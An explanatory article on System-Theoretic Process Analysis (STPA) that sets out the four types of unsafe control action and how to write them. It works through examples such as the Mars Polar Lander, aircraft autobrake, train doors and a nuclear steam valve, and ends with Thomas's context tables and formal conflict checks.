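# The four types of unsafe control action in STPA, and how to find and explain them

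## Accidents as failures of control, and the model that STPA analyses

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method, which engineers use to find out how a system could cause harm before it does. They model the system as a set of controllers that issue commands, ask when each command would be dangerous to give or withhold, and then look for reasons a controller might give or withhold it anyway.

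The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the method. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, devised the theory of accidents behind STPA. John Thomas, also at MIT, gave the steps their formal structure, according to MIT's profile *Dr. John P. Thomas*. Leveson (2026) reports in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that aviation, defence and car companies use STPA widely, and that process industries such as chemicals use it rather less.

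### The Mars Polar Lander

One of the Handbook's first examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999 as it descended to land. It was meant to slow down using the Martian atmosphere, a parachute and finally engines controlled by software. The engines had to stop as soon as the craft landed to avoid damaging it, so its legs had sensitive sensors that signalled contact to the software. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. These signals were expected, but nobody included them in the software requirements. Leveson and Thomas suggest this was because the software was not supposed to be running when the legs unfolded, but its engineers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor. The software registered the false signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. *STPA Introduction*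 (Thomas, 2024) gives the impact speed as 50 miles an hour.

The lander sent back no data during its descent, so this sequence is a reconstruction. Investigators judged it the most probable cause, though the Handbook presents it as settled.

This accident interests Leveson and Thomas because no component had failed. The vibration in the legs stayed within the design limits, the sensors passed on a momentary signal as required, and the computer cut the engines as specified. An engineer checking lists of ways the hardware and software could fail would have found nothing that matched. Leaving the noise out of the requirements was certainly a mistake, and one could call it a failure, but the mistake was about how the legs and the software would affect each other, so a search through the parts one at a time is unlikely to find it.

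### From chains of events to control

Older methods of hazard analysis mostly treat an accident as a chain of events. In the Handbook's example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the operating pressure ruptures the tank, and fragments injure someone nearby. Engineers prevent such an accident by breaking the chain, for example with a stronger tank or a barrier around it. If they can assign a probability to each event, they can also calculate the probability of the whole chain. One such method, fault tree analysis, works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

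Leveson and Thomas explain that the approach assumes components operate independently and behave the same way alone as they do in the whole system. It also assumes there are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and that interactions can be examined in pairs. The arithmetic requires events that happen at random with some stable frequency. Leveson and Thomas accept that all this was true, or close enough, of the electromechanical systems that engineers used to build. The assumptions don't fit software, because a program does the same thing every time the same conditions arise, and the trouble usually comes from conditions that nobody thought to specify.

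Leveson's alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. A system stays safe as long as something enforces certain constraints on its behaviour, and accidents happen when that enforcement is inadequate. For the lander, one such constraint would be that the engines keep firing until the craft is on the ground, but nothing in the design enforced it against a false touchdown signal. Leveson also redefines risk in terms of how well the controls can enforce the constraints, rather than the usual combination of the probability and severity of failures.

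STAMP still covers accidents that involve component failures. In another case from the Handbook, two lithium-ion aircraft batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013, although the manufacturer had predicted that a battery cell would vent only once in 10 million flight hours. The aircraft had a system that cleared smoke by opening valves, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered it, so the valves could not move. A component failed, and an interaction between components then disabled the protection against that failure. Leveson and Thomas therefore argue that the chain-of-events model is a subset of STAMP, and that a tool built on STAMP can include everything the older tools find. This seems right in theory, but it does not establish what a particular team of analysts will find in practice.

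### The control loop

The basic unit of STAMP is the feedback control loop, like the one a thermostat uses. Thomas describes the lander's crash in terms of this loop, roughly as follows.

| Part of the loop | What it is | On the lander |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | A person, program or organisation that issues commands | The software in charge of the descent engines |
| Control algorithm | The controller's way of deciding which command to give | Shut the engines off once the craft is on the ground |
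| Process model | The controller's beliefs about the process and its surroundings | The craft is on the ground (false) |
| Control action | A command that the controller can give | Shut off the engines |
| Controlled process | Whatever the commands act on | The engines and the descending craft |
| Feedback | Information that the controller receives about the process | A touchdown signal from the legs |

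Unfolding the legs shook the sensors, which gave the controller false feedback and so a false belief. Its algorithm was sound given that belief, but the command it produced came a few seconds too early.

When the controller is a program, "belief" is a figure of speech, and the process model may be only a few stored variables. A human controller's process model is what psychologists call a mental model, and the control algorithm is a set of operating procedures or decision rules. The same diagram can therefore represent both pilots and software, which is much of its appeal to engineers who have to analyse the two together. A fuller version also shows the actuators that carry out commands and the sensors that produce feedback, but analysts usually leave these out until the last step of STPA.

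Thomas borrows a test for such loops from W. Ross Ashby, an early theorist of cybernetics. To control a process, a controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to determine its state, and a model of it. The lander's software had a goal and could act through the engines, but it had no dependable way to determine whether the lander was on the ground or still in the air.

### Authority without obedience

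Most systems contain many loops, and the output of one controller is often a command to another. Analysts arrange the loops in a control structure, a diagram in which a higher position means more authority. In a simple one for aviation, air traffic control sits above the flight crew, the crew above the aircraft's automation, and the automation above the physical equipment. Downward arrows are control actions and upward arrows are feedback. The automation is both a controller of the equipment and a controlled process for the crew.

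An arrow pointing down means that the design gives someone a way to send a command. The command may still fail to arrive, be incorrect, or not be followed. Leveson and Thomas insist on this because STPA exists to examine those possibilities, and assuming obedience in the diagram would rule them out before the analysis began. Sometimes it is safer not to follow a command. Air traffic control has authority over pilots, but pilots may disregard an instruction when the safety of the flight requires it.

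Influence is also different from authority. A pilot who declares an emergency will get a response from air traffic control, but the declaration is feedback, because pilots do not manage the airspace and cannot give controllers orders. Beginners find this distinction hard, but Leveson and Thomas think that mistakes over it seldom matter much. An analyst who labels a command as feedback will miss it when looking for unsafe commands, but should find the same problem later when looking for causes, which include missing and delayed feedback.

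The diagram shows who can command and inform whom, but it typically leaves out where things are, so it won't show a fire spreading from one component to its neighbour.

### The four steps and the standing of the Handbook

STPA applies this model in four steps.

1. Define the purpose of the analysis: the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the constraints that would prevent the hazards.
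2. Model the control structure.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, meaning the ways in which giving a command, withholding it, mistiming it or holding it for the wrong length of time could lead to a hazard.
4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur, or why a safe one might have no effect.

The 2018 Handbook still appears to be the current edition. Leveson cited it as the reference for STPA in April 2026, and the publication list of MIT's STAMP group, which runs to January 2026, shows no newer edition. At least one part of STPA practice has changed since 2018. Thomas introduced a new treatment of the step 4 scenarios in 2024, and Vernacchia (2025), in *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard*, gives it as an example of improvements practitioners should keep up with.

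The standard in that title is J3307, SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025). It defines the terms and steps of an analysis and the documents it has to produce, so that a customer or a regulator can demand a compliant STPA. Its companion document is J3187, SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023). Vernacchia, who chairs the task force behind J3307, explains that J3307 covers what an analysis must contain, while J3187 covers how to carry it out.

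*Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an early use of the SAE standard J3307 to audit a government-funded project that had spent years applying STPA to an important information system, with disappointing results. Of the 70 items on the audit worksheet, 57 scored zero and none got full marks. The team had used the vocabulary of STPA but skipped most of the work. SAE published the standard only in March 2025, which excuses some of the zeros. The auditors are also not neutral about whether to blame the method or its users, since Thomas co-developed STPA and Young created its security variant. The audit is still a useful warning that a document can be full of STPA terms but contain little of the analysis.

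Several industry standards also refer to STPA. MIT's *STPA in Industry Standards and Processes* (2024) lists ISO/PAS 21448 for cars, RTCA DO-356A for the security of aircraft systems, IEC 63187 for defence, and two guides to digital controls in nuclear plants from EPRI, an American research institute for electric power. Some entries on that list were still drafts, as was AIR6913, a document on using STPA in the development of civil aircraft. In *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance*, Thomas (2025) reported that 48 of 80 votes (60%) were in favour of AIR6913, short of the 75% it needed to pass. ICAO (2024), the United Nations body for civil aviation, has issued guidance on STPA, and American, European and Brazilian regulators contributed experts to the FAA's *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (2024).

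### Step 1 on an aircraft: losses, hazards and constraints

The Handbook's main worked example is an aircraft that has to slow down on the ground. The analysis begins with losses, which are harms to something stakeholders value, and the stakeholders decide which ones count. Three losses on the Handbook's list matter here: loss of life or injury (L-1), loss of or damage to the vehicle (L-2) and loss of customer satisfaction (L-5).

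A hazard is a state of the system that, in worst-case surroundings, will lead to a loss. STPA separates hazards from losses because engineers control only part of what produces a loss. The designers of a nuclear plant can't control the wind or move the nearest city, but they can do something about a release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. In the braking example, the hazard, H-4, is that an aircraft on the ground gets too close to other objects. The Handbook traces each hazard to the losses it can cause, which for H-4 are L-1, L-2 and L-5. These traces are worth checking. This one omits L-3, damage to objects outside the vehicle, though an aircraft that rolls into a fuel truck would surely cause some.

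Leveson and Thomas describe several mistakes that people make at this point. The most tempting is to list a component failure as a hazard. "Brake failure" is only one possible cause of H-4, and an analyst who starts from it will look for broken brakes and may never consider working brakes that receive no command. Another mistake is to use the word "unsafe" in a hazard. "Aircraft experiences unsafe flight" is circular, because the list of hazards is supposed to define what unsafe means for this system. Reviewers also find it hard to see what is missing from a list of more than about seven to ten hazards, and the remedy is to group the hazards and bring the detail back later. Finally, a hazard must be a state that the designers never want, so "aircraft in flight" is not one, even though accidents can begin in that state.

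Inverting a hazard gives a constraint. H-4, for example, gives the constraint that the aircraft must keep some minimum distance from objects on the ground. The constraint shouldn't name a device for keeping that distance, since that would rule out better designs before anyone had considered them.

H-4 is still too broad to be much use in analysing brakes, so the Handbook refines it by identifying what someone has to control to prevent it, namely deceleration, acceleration and steering. These yield ten sub-hazards. H-4.1 reads "Deceleration is insufficient upon landing, rejected takeoff, or during taxiing". The matching constraint, SC-6.1, requires the aircraft to begin decelerating within a certain number of seconds of a landing or rejected takeoff, and at no less than a certain rate. Both numbers are still "TBD" (to be determined), which is normal so early in a design. The constraint also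 omits taxiing, which H-4.1 includes, so inverting a hazard still takes some care.

Another of the ten, H-4.3, is deceleration during takeoff after V1, the speed above which the aircraft can no longer stop on the runway. Braking can therefore prevent one sub-hazard and cause another.

### Step 2 on an aircraft: the crew, the BSCU and the brakes

To build the control structure, the analyst asks which parts of the aircraft could enforce SC-6.1. Wheel brakes and reverse thrust both could. The Handbook uses the wheel brakes as its example and adds a computer, the Brake System Control Unit (BSCU), between them and the flight crew. The crew commands the BSCU, which commands the brakes. The crew can also bypass the BSCU and brake manually.

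Each of the three is then given responsibilities that trace back to the constraints. The wheel brakes slow the wheels on command. The crew decides when braking is needed and whether to use automatic, normal or manual braking, sets up the BSCU, and takes over if it malfunctions. These duties determine the crew's control actions, which are to arm and set the BSCU, disarm it, and brake by hand.

The analyst derives the feedback from the same list of duties by working out what information the controller needs for each one, and then what could supply it.

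| Controller and duty | What it must know | Possible feedback |
|---|---|---|
| BSCU: brake when the crew asks | The crew is asking for braking | Brake pedal |
| BSCU: pulse the brakes in a skid | The aircraft is skidding | Wheel speeds; inertial reference unit, which senses the aircraft's motion |
| BSCU: brake automatically on landing or rejected takeoff | The aircraft has landed, or the crew has rejected the takeoff | Weight on the wheels; angle of the throttle lever |
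| Flight crew: disable a faulty BSCU | The BSCU is malfunctioning | Reports of BSCU faults |

The weight-on-wheels feedback may be unreliable. In another of the Handbook's cases, a Tupolev airliner touched down so softly in a crosswind at Moscow in 2012 that its weight-on-wheels switches did not activate, so the thrust reversers that depended on them stayed shut. The pilots assumed that the reversers had deployed as usual and called for high engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment. A BSCU that relied on the same switches could also fail to detect a landing. At this stage the analyst only records the feedback path, then examines how it might mislead the controller in step 4.

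The last refinement splits the BSCU into a hydraulic controller and an Autobrake controller. Autobrake can give a Brake command without the crew touching the pedals, and the Handbook begins its search for unsafe control actions with that command.

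## The four types and how to write an unsafe control action

In STPA, whether a command is unsafe depends on the context. Autobrake's Brake command, for example, is useful on landing and dangerous on takeoff. Leveson and Thomas define an unsafe control action (UCA) as a control action that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case environment. They point out that engineers would never have included a command that was unsafe in every context.

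For each command in the control structure, the analyst looks for contexts in which one of four things would lead to a hazard:

1. The controller does not provide the command.
2. The controller provides the command.
3. The controller provides a command that might have been safe, but too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops the command too soon or applies it for too long.

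The fourth type applies only to continuous commands, such as pressure on a pedal, because discrete commands, such as the press of a button, have no duration.

### The Brake command

The Handbook gives six UCAs for Autobrake's Brake command. The "landing roll" is the aircraft's run along the runway after touchdown.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | UCA-1: Autobrake does not provide Brake during the landing roll when the BSCU is armed | H-4.1 |
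| Provided | UCA-2: Autobrake provides Brake during a normal takeoff | H-4.3, H-4.6 |
| Provided | UCA-5: Autobrake provides Brake during the landing roll, but with too little braking | H-4.1 |
| Provided | UCA-6: Autobrake provides Brake during the landing roll, but brakes one side more than the other | H-4.1, H-4.2 |
| Too late | UCA-3: Autobrake provides Brake more than TBD seconds after touchdown | H-4.1 |
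| Stopped too soon | UCA-4: Autobrake stops providing Brake on landing before the aircraft has slowed to TBD taxi speed | H-4.1 |

H-4.1 is insufficient deceleration, H-4.2 is deceleration that turns the aircraft towards other objects, H-4.3 is deceleration after V1, and H-4.6 is too little acceleration during takeoff. In its running text, the Handbook links UCA-2 to H-4.5 instead of H-4.6. This looks like a slip, because H-4.5 is uneven acceleration.

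Leveson and Thomas label the table as partial. It has no entry for braking too early, such as before the wheels touch the ground, or for braking too long. One type can produce several UCAs, as "provided" does here, or none. Every UCA must link to at least one hazard. If an important UCA links to no hazard, the analyst probably missed one in step 1, and goes back to add it.

The analyst can then invert each UCA to get a controller constraint. UCA-2 becomes "Autobrake must not provide Brake during a normal takeoff", and UCA-3 becomes "Autobrake must provide Brake within TBD seconds of touchdown". Programmers can implement these constraints, and testers can check them once a number replaces TBD. In *STPA Guide*, a manual from the Finnish research institute VTT, Berger (2024) leaves all such constraints until after step 4 because she thinks writing them at this stage brings too little benefit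 for the extra effort. Leveson rates them more highly, writing in her earlier book *Engineering a Safer World* that for some systems they may be sufficient even without a search for causes.

### The five parts, and the trouble with context

A complete UCA has five parts. In UCA-2, the source is Autobrake, the type is "provides", the control action is the Brake command, the context is "during a normal takeoff", and the link is to hazards H-4.3 and H-4.6. The parts can appear in any order. Thomas's MIT thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2013), set out the first four parts, and the Handbook adds the link. Berger also links each UCA to the safety constraint it would violate.

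The same form works for people. One UCA for the flight crew is not powering off the BSCU when the wheel brakes behave abnormally. Another is powering it off when the brakes are working normally and the aircraft needs the anti-skid function. Both UCAs involve the same command, and the context determines whether giving or withholding it is unsafe.

Four of the Handbook's eight tips for avoiding mistakes in UCAs are about the context. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the two most instructive mistakes with variants of UCA-2.

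| Version | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Autobrake provides Brake during normal takeoff | Correct |
| Autobrake provides Brake, resulting in a collision | Incorrect: gives an outcome and no context |
| Autobrake provides Brake when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing | Incorrect: gives a belief and not the true state |

A UCA that states the outcome instead of the context isn't useful for writing requirements. Inverting it gives "Autobrake must not brake in a way that results in a collision", and a programmer can't tell from this when the software should withhold the command. A UCA may also mention the outcome, but it still needs the context.

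In practice, it is easy to describe a bad result without saying when the action would be wrong. *Unsafe Control Actions in the Time Domain* (Wijayratne, 2024) describes how flight-test engineers at Boeing struggled with this step. In one of their draft UCAs, an equipment operator switched off the power to end a test, which caused the aircraft's control laws to change abruptly. The team then realised that switching off the power was sometimes the right thing to do.

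The version with the belief has a different flaw. It names one possible cause of the UCA, but Autobrake might also brake during takeoff because of a programming error, even if its process model correctly showed a takeoff. An analyst who writes the false belief into the UCA narrows the search for causes before step 4 begins. The resulting constraint would also be impossible to follow, since a controller with a false belief cannot tell that it is false.

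Words like "early" and "late" can also hide a missing context. In one of Thomas's examples, a space station's robotic arm captures a visiting vehicle "too early". An engineer can do little with that description until someone explains what the arm should have waited for. Thomas rewrites it as capturing the vehicle while its thrusters are on, which the designers can prevent.

### Safeguards are no excuse

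Leveson and Thomas keep UCA-1 on the list even though the crew can bypass the BSCU and brake by hand. STPA is a worst-case method, and the manual brakes might not work or might not be enough. They also argue that nobody would deliberately design Autobrake to ignore a landing just because there is a backup. Ideally, the analysis starts before anyone has chosen the safeguards, and its results help decide which ones the system needs. Thomas applies the same rule to a nuclear plant, where a command that inadvertently opens a relief valve is hazardous even if an emergency system could supply the lost cooling.

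The analyst also doesn't have to argue about how likely the worst case is. If Autobrake brakes early in a takeoff, the crew may notice and disable the BSCU with no harm done. If it brakes just after V1 with a strong tailwind, the aircraft may run off the runway. Both are instances of UCA-2, and the designers want to prevent both.

Mukaiyama (2025), in *UCA(Unsafe Control Action)の識別のコツ* ("Tips for identifying UCAs"), similarly advises analysts not to ask at this step whether a Brake command could really occur during a normal takeoff, because step 4 deals with that. Mukaiyama does allow them to drop a UCA that obviously could not happen, as long as they record the reason. This exception saves work but seems risky. The Mars Polar Lander's engineers could have used it to dismiss an engine shutdown while the legs were unfolding, since the software was not supposed to be running then.

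### Cases on the border between types

How designers implement a command can change a UCA's type. The Handbook's table treats Brake as continuous, so letting go too soon (UCA-4) belongs to the fourth type. If the designers replace Brake with two discrete commands, Start Brake and Stop Brake, UCA-4 becomes "Autobrake provides Stop Brake too early", which belongs to the third type. The analysis still captures the danger as long as it covers both commands. Similarly, the crew's Power Off command has "N/A" (not applicable) under duration, and the danger of leaving the BSCU off for too long appears under Power On, which the crew may give late or never. An "N/A" under duration is therefore safe only if the analysis also covers the opposite command.

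Leveson and Thomas treat a wrong amount or direction as a subcase of "providing". They divide this type into contexts where the command may never be safe (UCA-2), contexts where there may be too much or too little of it (UCA-5), and contexts where its direction may be wrong (UCA-6). The last two apply only to commands with an amount or direction, such as a Brake command that specifies how hard to brake. The border between "providing" and "not provided" is a bit blurred. Wijayratne's tables put an insufficient command under "providing", but the diagram that inspired them puts it under "not provided".

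A late command is the hardest case, because until it arrives the controller is not providing it. In Berger's worked example of an autonomous work machine, "not provided" already covers a late drive command. Petzold and von Hanxleden (2024), in *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, needed a more exact answer because they translate UCAs into temporal logic so that a program can check a design against them. They found that "not providing the command is hazardous" can mean two things.

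On one reading, the controller must send the command at every moment that the context lasts. Write $c$ for "the context holds", $a$ for "the controller sends the command" and $G$ for "at every moment". The rule is then

$$G(c \to a)$$

A controller that obeys this rule can't start too late or stop too soon, so those types would be redundant. On the other reading, which Petzold and von Hanxleden adopt, the controller must send the command at least once before the context ends. Lateness is then a separate fault, and their rule against it is

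$$(c \to a) \land G(\lnot c \to X(c \to a))$$

where $X$ means "at the next moment". In words, the controller must send the command as soon as the context begins. UCA-1 and UCA-3 make better sense on this second reading. If the designers set a limit of two seconds and Autobrake brakes after ten, it has met the constraint from UCA-1 and broken the one from UCA-3.

Petzold and von Hanxleden also reject several formulas from earlier work by Abdulkhaleq and colleagues. One of these, meant to catch late commands, would wrongly flag a controller that braked on time and kept braking. Members of a project team can also disagree, as these specialists do, about what "too late" means.

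Early commands overlap with "providing" in much the same way. Leveson's book gives the example of a high-energy power source behind a door. Her table has one entry for turning the power on while the door is open and another for turning it on too early, before the door has fully closed. If "open" means anything short of fully closed, the two entries are the same UCA.

Duplicates do little harm, but arguments about where to put a UCA take time. Wijayratne's team couldn't agree whether one action came too early for the recovery from a manoeuvre or stopped too soon for the manoeuvre itself. They made progress by first drawing each command as a line on a time chart of the manoeuvre, then writing the UCAs from the chart. Wijayratne reports more consistent results and shorter meetings, but gives no figures. Thomas accepts that "too early" and "too late" could be included in the broader types. He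 keeps them separate because, in his experience, analysts find more problems when a column prompts them to think about timing.

A command can also go to the wrong recipient, but the Handbook's five parts of a UCA don't include a destination. Thomas suggests adding one when a controller can give the same command to several recipients. Without a destination, the analyst can write the error as two UCAs, one for the recipient that gets a command that is unsafe for it and one for the recipient that doesn't get a command it needs. If the controller addresses the command correctly and the network misdelivers it, the problem belongs in step 4.

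### Are the four types complete?

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete" and say that no other category exists. They give no proof, and there doesn't seem to be a published one. Their argument is presumably something like this. In any given context, a controller either provides a command or doesn't. If not providing it leads to a hazard, the UCA is of the first type. If providing it leads to a hazard, then the command's content, timing or duration must be wrong for that context. "Content" here includes the case in which any version of the command would be wrong.

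Wijayratne's time chart shows much the same idea visually. A command appears as a line that rises when the controller starts the command and falls when the controller stops it. The line can be missing, reach the wrong height, rise at the wrong time or fall at the wrong time.

A controller either provides a control action or doesn't, so that split can't leave anything out. Any unsafe action that is provided but doesn't fit the timing or duration types counts as "providing". For example, Wijayratne's team also looked for "repetitive" commands, which are not among the Handbook's subcases. These fit under "providing" with a context such as "when the pilot has just given the same command", because Leveson and Thomas allow a context to include previous actions. Two controllers might also give commands that are safe separately but dangerous together, which fits only if the analyst thinks to include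 one controller's command in the context of the other's. The four types therefore seem to cover every case, though partly because "providing" is so broad.

The closest thing to a formal treatment is *FSTPA-I* (Asare, Lach and Stankovic, 2013). It rewrites the four types as six cases and needs to define only two of them, omission and commission, because the other four follow. A late command, for instance, is an omission followed by a commission, since it is absent when the system needs it and arrives when the system no longer needs it. This supports the idea that providing and not providing together cover everything, but it doesn't prove it for real systems, because the model allows only a finite set of states and one change of state at a time.

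Asare and colleagues also criticize an earlier STPA study, calling its use of "too early", "too late" and "out of sequence" imprecise and incorrect. The study concerned a Japanese cargo craft that astronauts capture with the space station's robotic arm. Before the capture, ground controllers enable a release mechanism so that the craft can break free in an emergency. The analysts concluded that enabling it too late would only delay the capture. Asare and colleagues reply that if the command comes after the capture has begun, the craft may be unable to separate when it has to. The analysts considered the right type of UCA but dismissed it because they hadn't settled what the command would be too late for.

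The history of the types also suggests that an analysis can miss hazardous commands even when its categories are complete. Early applications of STPA looked for commands that stopped too soon but not for commands that went on too long. Thomas reports that "applied too long" was added to the list in 2011, after his more systematic procedure found hazardous commands that earlier analyses had missed. By the argument above, the older list was already logically complete, since those commands could always have gone under "providing", but analysts still overlooked them.

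Another revision narrowed what the types cover. In both Leveson's book and Thomas's thesis, the first type was a command that "is not provided or is not followed". The Handbook drops "not followed" and moves commands that are given but not carried out to the loss scenarios of step 4. Recent work such as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) follows the Handbook. The division is tidier because a UCA now always concerns what the controller does. However, the claim to completeness now covers only the commands a controller gives or withholds, and hazards can arise without any UCA.

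Even within those limits, four complete categories do not give an analyst a complete list of UCAs. Mukaiyama describes writing a UCA as filling in a template. Picking a hazard, a control action and one of the four types is almost mechanical, and for the Brake command and the ten sub-hazards of H-4 it produces 40 unfinished sentences such as "Autobrake provides Brake, which leads to H-4.3". The analyst then has to think of a context that makes each sentence true, or decide that there isn't one, which Mukaiyama says takes experience, knowledge, common sense and imagination. Thomas's thesis offers a more systematic way to search for contexts, but he acknowledges that the analyst must still identify the conditions that matter.

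## Finding the dangerous contexts with Thomas's context tables

The four types give an analyst questions to ask about a command, but not the situations to ask them about. An analyst who writes "the operator opens the train doors while the train is moving" has found one dangerous context but can't tell how many others remain. In his thesis, Thomas replaces this ad hoc search with a procedure in which the analyst breaks the context into variables, lists the values each can take, and judges every combination in a table.

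In the train example, "moving" is one value of a variable, the train's motion, so the analyst also has to consider a stopped train. The analyst then looks for other variables, such as the train's location.

### From hazards to variables

The variables come from the hazards defined in step 1. Thomas illustrates this with a proton therapy machine, which treats a tumour by irradiating a precise area of the patient. One hazard is that the machine irradiates a prohibited area. This hazard contains two variables, the area the machine is about to irradiate and the areas it must avoid.

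The analyst then splits each variable into the factors that determine it. The irradiated area depends on the beam and on the patient's position, which depends on where the table is and how the patient lies on it. Thomas calls the result a process model hierarchy. At its lowest level, an analyst can write UCAs about a single motor that moves the table and still trace them back to the original hazard. If the design changes, the analyst can also use the hierarchy to see which parts of the analysis need redoing.

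A controller can't avoid a dangerous context that it has no information about, so its process model must include at least the variables that appear in its UCAs. Engineers can use this requirement to check an existing design for missing feedback or to decide what feedback a new design should provide.

With the variables in hand, the analyst takes one command at a time:

1. List the possible values of each variable.
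2. Write a row for every combination of values.
3. Judge whether giving the command in that row is hazardous at any time, if too early, or if too late.
4. In a second table, judge whether withholding the command is hazardous.

### Opening the train doors

Thomas's main example is an automated train door controller with three hazards: the doors close on a person in the doorway, the doors open while the train is moving or not in a station, and people cannot get out during an emergency. The controller can open the doors, stop opening them, close them, or stop closing them. Because stopping is a separate command, the tables need no columns for duration.

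For the "open" command, Thomas starts with the train's motion, its position, and whether there is an emergency, which he defines as any condition that requires evacuation. Three variables with two values each give eight combinations. He merges rows where a variable makes no difference, which leaves five.

| Motion | Emergency | Position | Combinations | Hazardous at any time? | If too early? | If too late? |
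|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | None | Either | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moving | Present | Either | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stopped | Present | Either | 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Stopped | None | Away from platform | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stopped | None | At platform | 1 | No | No | No |

The timing columns add information in only one row, where the train has stopped in an emergency. The controller should open the doors in that context, and opening them late is hazardous.

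In the table for withholding the command, Thomas adds a fourth variable, whether someone is in the doorway. That doubles the combinations to 16, which he merges into six rows.

| Motion | Emergency | Position | Doorway | Combinations | Hazardous if withheld? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | None | At platform | Clear | 1 | No |
| Stopped | None | Away from platform | Clear | 1 | No |
| Stopped | None | At platform | Person | 1 | Yes |
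| Stopped | None | Away from platform | Person | 1 | No |
| Stopped | Present | Either | Either | 4 | Yes |
| Moving | Either | Either | Either | 8 | No |

The top row describes an ordinary stop where the doors stay shut. It counts as safe only because the three hazards don't include inconvenience to passengers.

The two tables yield six UCAs. Three involve opening the doors when the train is moving without an emergency, moving with an emergency, or stopped away from a platform without an emergency. Two involve not opening them when someone is in the doorway at a platform or when a stopped train has an emergency. The last is opening them more than X seconds after a train stops in an emergency.

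Some of the judgements are debatable. In the first table, Thomas marks opening the doors of a moving train in an emergency as hazardous and calls the row a conflict, because the alternative is to trap the passengers inside. Yet the second table marks keeping the doors shut on a moving train as not hazardous, with or without an emergency. If there is a conflict, the answer for an emergency should be "yes", since people who can't leave a burning train are in danger even while it moves. He may have had a solution in mind, because he suggests letting passengers escape into the next car and applying the brakes automatically. But those are safeguards, and a control action still counts as a UCA when safeguards exist.

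He also marks it as safe to open the doors away from a platform in an emergency, although the second hazard, as worded, covers this case. Evacuation surely matters more, but he doesn't state that he is ranking one hazard above another.

The tables also miss a UCA. Suppose the doors close on someone at a platform and the controller reopens them a minute later. In the second table, never reopening them is hazardous, so reopening them too late should be hazardous as well. But the first table has no column for the doorway, and its "at platform" row lists a late command as safe. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides on the same example, does include door obstruction when the command is given, and also whether the door is already open. With five variables, the full table has 32 combinations.

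### Closing a steam valve

Thomas also tried the procedure on a nuclear plant in a case study funded by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In this type of plant, radioactive coolant from the reactor heats clean water in a steam generator, and the steam drives a turbine. The main steam isolation valve is on the pipe that carries the steam away and normally stays open.

There are three reasons to close the valve: a ruptured tube in the steam generator, which lets radioactive coolant into the clean water; a leak in the pipe that supplies the water; or a leak in the steam line. Closing the valve also cuts off the reactor's usual way of losing heat, so other systems must cool it. The fourth variable is whether they can. The table has 16 rows, which fall into four groups.

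| Rows | Rupture or leak | Other cooling | Closing the valve | Not closing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Adequate | Hazardous: needless shutdown | Not hazardous |
| 2–8 | At least one | Adequate | Not hazardous if timed correctly | Hazardous |
| 9 | None | Inadequate | Hazardous: shutdown and overheating | Not hazardous |
| 10–16 | At least one | Inadequate | Hazardous | Hazardous |

In rows 2 to 8, closing the valve too late can release radioactive coolant or run the steam generator dry, depending on what has broken. After a tube rupture, closing it too early is also hazardous, because the pressure in the steam generator has to come down first.

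In rows 10 to 16, the controller has no safe option. After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas concluded that earlier safety analyses may not have considered these seven rows for this valve. The group's working assumption for row 10, where a tube has ruptured but neither pipe leaks, was that it may be best to leave the valve open and accept contamination and costly repairs to keep cooling the reactor. For rows 11 to 16, where at least one pipe leaks, they assumed it may be best to close the valve, since leaving it open could eventually leave too little water in the steam generator to cool the reactor.

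Existing controllers ignore the state of the other cooling systems and may close the valve after any rupture. The proposal therefore differs from them mainly in row 10, where it calls for the opposite action. Thomas presents these answers as assumptions for experts to review. The case study also had no comparison group, so it can't show that the full table was necessary. Just asking about the other cooling systems might have been enough.

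### The formal definition and the test for conflicts

Thomas formally writes a UCA as $(SC, T, CA, Co)$, where the terms are the source controller, type, control action and context. For example, the train door controller ($SC$) provides ($T$) the open command ($CA$) while the train is moving ($Co$). He still taught this form a decade later, in *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (2023).

The definition allows only two types, provided and not provided. Timing can be part of the context, as it was for the robotic arm, so the early and late columns in the tables are only prompts for the analyst.

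The context is a set of conditions, each pairing a variable with one of its values. A program can therefore generate every possible combination of controller, type, command and context. A combination is a UCA only if it can cause a hazard, so engineers remove the harmless ones. A program would need a complete and accurate model of the system to do this for them, and such a model seldom exists early in a design.

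The tables also lead to requirements. For a given controller and command, write $HP(H,c)$ for "providing the command in context $c$ causes hazard $H$", $HNP(H,c)$ for "not providing it causes $H$", and $R(c)$ for "the controller must provide it". A safe design has to satisfy two rules for every hazard and context:

$$HP(H,c) \to \lnot R(c) \qquad\qquad HNP(H,c) \to R(c)$$

In words, the controller must never give a command where giving it is hazardous, and must always give it where withholding it is hazardous. If both are hazardous in the same context, no design can satisfy both rules. A program can search for such contexts by checking that, for any two hazards $H_1$ and $H_2$,

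$$HP(H_1,c) \to \lnot HNP(H_2,c)$$

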